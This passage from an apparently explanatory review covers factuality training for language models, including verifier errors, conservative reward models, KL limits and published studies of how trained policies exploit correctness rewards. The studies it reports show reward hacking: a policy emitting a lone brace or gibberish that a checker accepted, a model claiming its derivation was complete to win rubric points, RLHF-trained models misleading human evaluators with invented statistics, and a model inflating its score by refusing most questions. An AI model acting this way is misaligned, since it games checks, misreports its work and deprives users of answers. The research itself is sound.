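| Checks only recall | 0.69 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.71 |
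| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.88, 0.84 |
| A language model extracts the cited features | 0.87 |

The two verifiers that ignored unnecessary features rewarded long lists of them. In one run with the sufficiency check, the verifier gave the trained model 0.94 when its true reward was 0.67. The outdated policy and the language model mostly ranked explanations correctly and did no clear harm. Checking only the decision failed because nearly every answer passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

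Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. These measurements, together with a short trial of how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted which kind of failure would occur. A developer can measure a verifier's errors this way without training a policy, but needs a set of answers whose true quality is known.

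### Why overestimates do more harm

In that experiment, heavy random misreading lowered the true reward about as much as the two verifiers that scored too high. Overestimates look worse after adjusting for how often each verifier preferred the worse explanation and how many training steps changed the policy, with verifiers that scored too high doing 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5, and much less damage from the sufficiency check (between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of 0.22). The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

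The difference comes from what each mistake teaches the policy. Suppose a biography earns +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, the values Kang and colleagues used. A claim with a probability *m* of being true has an expected reward of 5*m* − 3, which gives the same break-even point of 0.6 as for their short answers. Consider a reward model that misjudges two kinds of claim:

| Claims about | Estimated chance of being true | Actual chance | Reward per claim in training | True value per claim | What the policy learns |
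|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure people's early careers | 70% | 20% | +0.5 | −2.0 | To add more |
| Well-known people's awards | 40% | 90% | −1.0 | +1.5 | To leave them out |

The underestimate leads the policy to drop some true claims, but the loss to the reader ends once they are all gone. Because the overestimate rewards every further invention, the policy can keep adding them without any natural limit. As it does, these inventions make up a growing share of what the reward model scores.

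This reasoning assumes that the mistakes occur in a recognisable kind of answer, and it may not hold if they occur at random. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances.

### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues suspected that a reward model, like a policy, makes a blind guess when its input is unfamiliar. They tested this by training reward models to judge short answers as right or wrong. The reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and low scores when they were all wrong.

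This suggests that the trainer can avoid overestimates by collecting answers from the same pretrained model that will become the reward model, having them checked, and training the reward model on the results. Most of that model's claims about subjects unfamiliar to it are false, so the reward model learns to score unfamiliar claims low. Kang and colleagues call the result a conservative reward model. If the answers come from a stronger model instead, many of the claims about these subjects are true, so the reward model learns to score unfamiliar claims high, even though it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

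They compared the two approaches on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. Llama 2 7B served as the pretrained model for both the policies and the reward models. The standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers and the conservative one from Llama 2's own answers to the same prompts. FActScore checked the claims in both cases, and each reward model had 10,000 labelled examples per task. The policies first learned to imitate the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles and then trained with PPO, under identical settings apart from the reward model. These are the average shares of claims that FActScore found true on new prompts:

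| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. The two PPO policies made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false ones. It also made at least as many true claims as the supervised model, so it had not become more accurate just by saying less. It did become vaguer on obscure subjects. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog that lived with a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets. This answer still contained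 an error, because the show was not a series of films.

The gains are large, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, FActScore both supplied the training labels and measured the results, and nobody checked the answers independently. Second, the conservative reward model was trained on text that resembled the policy's writing, while the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5's. Some of the conservative model's advantage may come from this closer match rather than from its low scores on unfamiliar claims. Training with the standard reward model still gave better results than supervised training, so its overestimates limited the gain without reversing it.

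The method is most useful when checking every training answer would be too slow, because the developer only has to check enough answers to train the reward model. Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow and expensive to use directly during PPO.

### KL limits, early stopping and ensembles

A KL limit is easy to apply and needs no extra information about truth. The best evidence for it is Gao's curve, where the gold reward falls only after the policy has moved well away from the starting model, so a policy kept close to that model cannot reach the decline. Rafailov and colleagues also found that IPO, which kept the policy closer to the starting model than DPO did under the same setting, was less prone to decline.

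However, the KL limit can also block improvements. In Li and colleagues' experiments, when each problem had its own accepted error, ordinary training removed most of the errors by itself. A strong KL penalty prevented this, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. Kang and colleagues used a fairly strong penalty with both reward models, but it did not make up for the standard model's overestimates. A KL limit makes most sense with a learned reward model trained on little data, where Aouad and colleagues' result also supports a tighter limit. It makes less sense with a pass-or-fail verifier whose mistakes are isolated.

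A KL penalty can also fail when a reward model enormously overrates a few answers. Suppose the starting model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. Thomas Kwa and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, which Moya and colleagues cite, that KL penalties do not solve this problem. The problem does not arise when the reward never exceeds 1.

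Early stopping means measuring accuracy on held-out questions at intervals during training and keeping the best version of the policy. It works if accuracy rises before it falls. In the simulations by Moya and colleagues, it would have helped when errors initially made up 30% of accepted answers. It would have been unnecessary at 10%, and at 50% the best version was the untrained one. Rafailov and colleagues found that models with loose KL limits often performed best after training on a quarter of the data, so measuring accuracy only at the end can miss the peak.

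The measurement has to come from somewhere other than the verifier. Rafailov and colleagues found that the usual training statistics, such as the loss, were not strongly related to summary quality, and the proof by Moya and colleagues rules out relying on the training record in general. Independent checks take time. If a policy's accuracy is about 80%, checking 400 answers measures it to within about four percentage points. Tian and colleagues cite nine minutes per biography for professional fact-checkers, so checking 400 biographies would take 60 hours for each version of the policy. Short answers are much quicker to check, so frequent measurement is more realistic for them.

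A reward that has stopped rising does not show that further training is safe either. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' runs with the verifier that checked only decisions, the verifier's reward stayed near its maximum, but the true reward ended 0.09 below that of the model trained on the exact reward.

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several and uses their average, their lowest score, or a penalty for disagreement. This helps if the models make different mistakes. If each of three models independently overrates 10% of false claims, all three overrate the same claim only 0.1% of the time, so taking the lowest score removes nearly all the overestimates. If they overrate the same claims, the figure stays at 10%. Aouad and colleagues cite papers by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. The title of the Eisenstein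 paper says ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Reward models in an ensemble are likely to make the same mistakes when they come from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels. If Kang and colleagues are right, several reward models built from Llama 2 and trained on GPT-3.5's answers would all tend to overrate claims about obscure people. An ensemble for factual training therefore needs members that differ in the facts they have learned or can look up, and running several models on every training answer takes more compute. If a matching rule has a wrong stored answer, extra copies of the rule don't help, and the developer has to correct the answer key.

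## How trained models exploit correctness rewards

A policy can often raise a correctness reward by giving up qualities that the reward doesn't measure. If the reward counts only true claims, the policy can say less or add irrelevant facts. If a model or a person decides what is correct, the policy can write text that misleads the judge. Researchers have tried to fix each of these exploits, with mixed results.

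### Precision without detail or relevance

An answer with one true claim and an answer with fifty both have a precision of 100%, but the short one is much easier to write. A reward for precision alone therefore favours saying less. Paying for the number of true claims as well creates another problem, because the policy can add facts that have little to do with the question, as in the answer about Leon Wildes that turned to immigration law. Chen and colleagues designed a reward with a term for each of these concerns:

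R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that VeriScore marks as supported. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The precision term has an extra 1 in the denominator to avoid division by zero. This also discourages very short answers, since one true claim scores 0.5, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. The detail term rewards each additional supported claim, but by less than the one before. The relevance term is meant to keep the answer on topic, because a judge comparing whole answers should prefer the one that addresses the question.

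The weights λ and μ determine whether padding an answer raises the reward. Suppose an answer has 25 claims, 20 of them supported, and the policy adds ten more, of which seven are supported. The precision term falls from 0.77 to 0.75. With λ = 0.1, the detail term rises by 0.029, which more than offsets the drop. With λ = 0.01, it rises by only 0.003, so the additions lower the reward. If μ = 0.1 and the additions stop the answer from beating the reference, the reward falls by another 0.1, so padding lowers it at either value of λ.

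Chen and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the most precise of ten answers it had generated for each question, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 further questions. The table shows averages across six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o selected the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
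|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, although Chen and colleagues had warned that it could make answers less detailed. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped prevent this, but it has little effect in an answer with forty claims. The win rate fell because some of the added facts were less relevant to the question.

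Adding the detail term raised the answers' scores on both factual measures but lowered GPT-4o's ratings of them. Chen and colleagues examined these answers and found more general statements that were true but irrelevant. The detail term was tiny at this weight, so the precision term probably caused much of this change. An easy general fact raises precision whenever it is more likely to be true than the average claim in the answer.

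The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points, and the exploit returned when λ rose to 0.1. The paper's main model uses the relevance term and sets λ to zero, so it has no separate reward for detail.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO. More accurate answers tended to be shorter, and the model exploited this by learning to write much shorter answers. To prevent this, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 10%. The DPO model reached a precision of 67.8%, close to the main GRPO model's 68.1%, but its win rate was 37.8%. Comparing these two models overstates GRPO's advantage, because the DPO pairs reflected precision alone. The GRPO model trained only for precision, which had a win rate of 43.5%, is a fairer comparison.

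No person checked these answers. Chen and colleagues used different models for the training and test versions of VeriScore, and a different judge for relevance, so the gains don't depend on the quirks of a single model. They could still depend on mistakes common to both versions of VeriScore.

### All-or-nothing credit

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), a 2025 method, gives an answer full reward if it passes a check against retrieved documents and none if it fails. This removes the incentive to pad answers with extra facts. Adding another true fact to an answer that already passes can't raise the reward, and may lower it if the checker rejects that fact.

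However, the incentive to leave claims out is stronger. Suppose an answer has twenty claims that are each 99% likely to be true and ten that are each 80% likely. Dropping the ten doubtful claims raises the expected precision from 93% to 99%. If the claims are independent, it also raises the chance that the whole answer is true from 9% to 82%. The reward therefore strongly favours dropping all ten, although about eight of them are probably true.

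A checker's mistakes also compound as answers get longer. If it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, an answer with thirty claims, all true, passes only 55% of the time. Long answers from a weak model may almost never pass, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from.

*Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026, compares Binary RAR and a graded VeriScore reward with a method that uses no reward during training. The method lets the model consider doubtful facts in its written reasoning but teaches it to leave them out of the answer. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps. The model learns by imitation to write the reasoning, a reliability label for each step, and the rewritten answer. Smaller models then go through another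 stage, in which they write their own responses and learn to match a larger trained model's token probabilities on them.

In a sample of 1,000 rewritten answers, precision rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 classified 96% of the rewritten answers as containing nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The table gives the trained models' average F1 scores under VeriScore on five sets of questions.

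| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstention training | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels and rewritten answers | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| The same, with the further stage | 66.1 | 70.6 | – | – |

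Results with the two rewards differed by less than a point on every model, so there is little reason to prefer either. Both rewards helped Llama considerably and did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models. Abstention training did badly because a model that refuses to answer a long question loses every true claim it could have made.

The reliability labels helped only when the answer used them. On Qwen3 14B, training with the labels but the original answers averaged 68.0, barely above the untrained model. Training with the rewritten answers but no labels averaged 69.7, and training with both averaged 73.1. When the researchers randomly flipped labels while the model was answering, marking more steps as reliable lengthened the answers and marking fewer shortened them, so the model acts on its own labels.

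Answers from the three Qwen models became 56% to 63% shorter. F1 could still rise because recall stops increasing once an answer contains a set number of supported claims, so cutting text beyond that point does not lower the score. F1 may therefore overstate the quality of these answers for a reader who wanted the extra detail.

The new method also had more help than the methods it was compared with, because GPT-5 rewrote the answers it trained on, while the reinforcement learning runs had only a score to learn from. Imitation gives the policy no reward to exploit during training, but it can still pass on VeriScore's mistakes, including its rejection of true but poorly documented facts.

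### Text that is not an answer

When a language model checks answers against a reference, the policy may find an output that contains no answer but that the checker accepts. Huang and colleagues saw this in mathematics, with a small model they had fine-tuned to recheck answers that the matching rules rejected. On a fixed test, fine-tuning had raised the share of correct answers missed by the rules that the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

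To see whether the policy was exploiting the checker, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the answers. GPT-4o's grades, which they call the oracle reward, agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The training reward stayed near the oracle reward for about 450 iterations, then jumped. Towards the end of the run, the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long, meaningless text, and the checker accepted these as matching the reference.

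A short trial run can be misleading because training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it by chance. A verifier may therefore look sound for hundreds of iterations before the exploit appears.

Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers on 471 problems with thirteen kinds of empty or misleading answer. The fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of answers consisting of empty symbols, compared with 23.6% for the same model before fine-tuning. Yet when the original model was used as the checker in training, there was no sign that policies exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect their policies were too weak to find its flaws. If so, a stronger policy might find them.

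The successful fix was a discriminative verifier, which outputs its verdict without writing out reasoning first. One such verifier, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of answers in any of six representative categories of misleading answer, while a generative verifier that was better at recognising correct answers accepted up to 28.5%. When xVerify-3B checked answers during training, the gap between training and oracle reward stayed below 0.004, and accuracy did not collapse late in the run.

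Huang and colleagues believe that misleading answers can more easily influence a verifier's verdict when the verifier writes out its reasoning. This is plausible, but both discriminative verifiers they tested belong to the xVerify family, so that family's training data could also explain their resistance to the attacks. Model size does not seem to explain it, because the version with half a billion parameters resisted the same attacks about as well as the other.

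### Criteria that the judge reads loosely

Medical and scientific questions often have no single reference answer, so developers may write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have a language model judge which ones the response meets. A rubric for a question about a medicine might award five points for giving both the adult and the child dose. If the judge awards those points to a response that gives only the adult dose, the policy gets no extra reward for including the child dose.

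In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how often such mistakes drive training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training verifier. A panel of three stronger models from different developers judged the same responses but had no influence on training.

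Every 25 iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. They called this share the exploitation rate.

| Verifier and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong acceptances, share of all judgements | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
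| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence than its level. A verdict that changes at random between checkpoints can also count as a new credit, so a weak verifier would produce a fairly high rate even if the policy never exploited it. Random changes don't explain why the rate kept climbing under GPT-4o-mini. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on the medical questions.

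On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. In 36% of the 53,447 cases across the four runs, the response had met only some parts of a criterion with several. In 35%, the verifier credited something the response had implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. These proportions barely changed during training. A developer could therefore remove part of the problem by writing narrower criteria, each with one checkable claim, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

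They did find a way to decide when to stop training that uses fewer resources. They asked the policy to answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. A small difference suggests that the policy has learned to write answers that meet the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward gave no indication of that peak.

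This does not contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues that a training record cannot reveal accepted errors, because the measure adds information from outside that record about how the policy responds to the rubric's wording. The measure also can't identify which criteria the verifier credited by mistake.

### Claims of correctness

A response can also earn reward by claiming to meet the criteria, if the judge accepts the claim. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL*, on science questions with rubrics. They compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. In one, the student imitated complete answers from a larger teacher that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. In the other, on-policy distillation (OPD), the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. Both students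 then trained with GRPO, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

After 600 steps, a text search found that 75.2% of responses from the student that had imitated complete answers contained phrases that mentioned the rubric or described the response as correct, complete or well structured, compared with 1.7% of the other student's responses. In one case, when asked for a physics derivation, the first student responded that the derivation was present, factual and at least 7,000 words long, and got full marks. The other student gave explicit formulas for the same problem and scored 0.648.

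Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged responses using the same judge, with an added instruction not to accept claims of correctness as evidence. The imitating student's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the OPD student's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge could therefore catch much of the exploit once its instructions covered it.

The habit may have begun with the teacher's instructions. If the teacher sometimes wrote that its answers met the criteria, the student would have copied this, and reinforcement learning would have strengthened the habit whenever the judge gave credit for it. Wang and colleagues also did a run without the instruction to maximise the score. That student learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content, so removing the instruction changed the exploit but did not prevent exploitation.

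OPD avoided most of the problem in this experiment, but it needs a stronger teacher and does not fix the judge's weakness. The size of its advantage is also uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, a separate judge had to quote supporting text before giving credit for content. On science questions, OPD then led by 0.735 to 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter student and by only 0.829 to 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter one, so the collapse to 0.404 is a poor guide to how much a typical trained student would lose. Requiring quotations during training would address the judge's weakness directly, but Wang and colleagues required them only for evaluation.

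### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the original model and the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

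The judges also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Training had these effects on the average ratings:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The fall in factual correctness is the most troubling result for anyone who uses a rubric to make a model more accurate, and the balance of the criteria probably caused it. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

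This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria. They also had only one training run for each setting, and their judges were models, which may penalise long answers more than readers would. The strong verifier reduced the damage. With the weak one, overall quality fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science. Even so, the best of the four policies beat the original model on only 37.6% of questions when the judges had no rubric.

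A reward can penalise false claims, as Kang and colleagues' biography reward did, but listing in advance everything that could make an answer misleading is much harder. Chen and colleagues' relevance term partly avoids the need for such a list by comparing whole answers. A developer could add a similar term to a rubric, but the reward would then rely again on a model's general preferences.

### Answers that convince people

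Human judges can overlook errors that sound right, as Schulman warned in 2023. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed RLFH, tested whether PPO makes this worse. They used two tasks with known, reliable answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, Llama 2 7B answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The study used 35 freelance evaluators for reading, 10 students for programming, and 250 questions for each task. Evaluators didn't know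 whether the model had produced an output before or after PPO.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests, and it matched their judgements almost as well as they matched each other's.

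| Effect of PPO | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so its outputs became more convincing without becoming correct. With the specific reward, evaluators of the reading task did worse than chance.

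The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs written after PPO, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Most evaluators, including nine of the ten programmers, became less accurate, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

The models' errors were harder to see after PPO. Before it, the reading model sometimes defended one option and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards it argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set for its problem, while the program from before PPO passed 58.3%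 of the full set but not all of the evaluator's tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using the reliable answers themselves as the reward, which they call the oracle reward. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than PPO itself.

The two tasks limit how far the result extends. Three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-token passage, and a specialist with an hour might not have been fooled. Llama 2 also has a context window of 4,096 tokens, shorter than the average passage. Unless Wen and colleagues shortened the passages, the model could not read the full text for many questions, so persuasion would have been an easier way to gain reward than finding the right answer. The programming result does not have this weakness, but its reward came from two simple tests rather than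 from people.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the behaviour with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but theirs did little better than chance on the PPO model's programs.

The rubric experiments of 2026 show a similar failure with language models as judges. The physics response that only described its derivation resembles the reading model's invented statistics, because both gave the judge a reason to approve instead of a correct answer. Wang and colleagues exposed most of these claims by changing the judge's instructions, which is easy when the judge is a model. Human evaluators need more time or better tools. A program could instantly check whether a quotation appears in the passage, but it still takes a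 careful reader to catch a genuine quotation that supports the wrong answer.

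## Whether the trained models are more factual

Most evidence that factuality training works comes from the developers of each method, who chose their own models, questions and scoring. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five of these methods. They then compared all five on one model with one set of tests.

Two of the methods learn from answers collected and scored before training. FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, uses DPO. FactAlign (2024) uses KTO, a relative of DPO that labels each answer as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, and it also labels single sentences. The other three methods score the policy's answers during training. KnowRL uses GRPO, FAITH uses PPO, and the method of Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, uses Dr. GRPO.

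### Reproducing the published results

The first round of experiments rebuilt each of the five methods in its original setting, using the developers' code, data and models where available. None reproduced in full. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography precision, compared with ordinary DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
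| FLAME | Win rate for helpfulness against ordinary DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH | Precision added by the PPO stage | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |

Some of these failures have ordinary explanations. FactAlign was retrained without a set of general preference data, and the original paper also reported a small drop without it. The model that FactAlign's developers released scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model. FactGRPO was trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and Amatya and colleagues predicted before testing it that the gain would be much smaller than the published one.

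FAITH's full system had a published gain of about ten points, but its final stage corrects answers using retrieved documents, so even in the published figures PPO contributed little of the gain. The reproduction left this stage out because its data and settings were unavailable at the time.

KnowRL's result reproduced, but it is a poor sign of factual knowledge. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model declined to answer 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The score rose because it is calculated only over attempted questions, and two correct out of 35 (5.7%) is a higher rate than nine out of 449 (2.0%). The released model also made far fewer errors, about 33 instead of 440, but almost entirely because it refused to answer more often.

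### Five methods on one model

To compare the methods on the same model, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each one. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, which needs much less computing power. Each method kept its own training data and settings. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other requests for factual information. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore graded the long ones.

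The table below gives all three outcomes for the short questions. The paper reports accuracy and abstention, and the wrong answers are the remainder.

| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, abstained | TruthfulQA, correct | TruthfulQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
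| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 47.3% | 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 80.1% | 2.9% |

No method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model on either test. FAITH did worst: it lost about 25 points on TruthfulQA, and on SimpleQA it answered every question and got 95% of them wrong. FactGRPO gave more than three times as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as the untrained model. Its 18-point loss on TruthfulQA is less serious than it sounds, because it abstained much more often there and gave fewer wrong answers.

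FLAME may be slightly better than its accuracy indicates. On SimpleQA, it gave 37 fewer wrong answers than the untrained model and only two fewer correct ones. This would be a small improvement under a score that penalises errors, but it could be chance because there was only one training run.

These are the results for biographies. The last two columns leave out claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the request.

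| Model | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies averaged three words. With so few claims, its F1 is close to zero. The only other significant gain is FactGRPO's 0.017 in F1 on relevant claims, which is no longer significant when the claim budget K is 23 instead of 20. On the other factual requests, no method produced a significant gain.

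### The supervised stage did most of the damage

FAITH's results worsened before PPO began, during fine-tuning on trivia questions with very short answers. After that stage, accuracy on TruthfulQA had fallen from 41.6% to 16.5%, abstention on SimpleQA from 81.2% to 0.1%, and the average biography from 274 words to three. PPO then moved TruthfulQA accuracy to 17.0% and did not change the length of the biographies. FactGRPO followed the same pattern, scoring 23.6% on TruthfulQA after its supervised stage and 23.1% at the end.

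In the methods with a supervised stage, the second stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether a model trains on fresh answers or a fixed set. Their results are consistent with that, but they provide little basis for comparison because the second stage had almost no effect under any algorithm.

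The rewards barely moved either. FactGRPO's average reward rose by 0.014 over the run, while single batches varied by up to 0.9. FAITH's rose from −0.37 to −0.34. When the researchers applied FLAME's reward to every model's answers and adjusted for length, the untrained model scored higher than FLAME. These runs are therefore mostly examples of training that failed to raise the proxy reward, rather than of over-optimisation.

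This matters for the paper's claim of reward hacking in FactGRPO. The reward certainly has a loophole, because off-topic answers can score well. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model from the first run replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision part of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and got 0.67. That run omitted the relevance term, but the term can add only 0.1, and a second run that included it behaved much the same.

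However, the trained model did not use the loophole more than the others. Of FactGRPO's biographies, 36% contained at least one claim that was true but irrelevant, the lowest rate among the models that wrote at length. The highest was 46%. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each FactGRPO biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues saw their policy drift towards irrelevant facts in longer training, so the loophole can be exploited, but FactGRPO's 400 training steps with an adapter were probably too few for it to learn to do so.

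### How far the scores can be trusted

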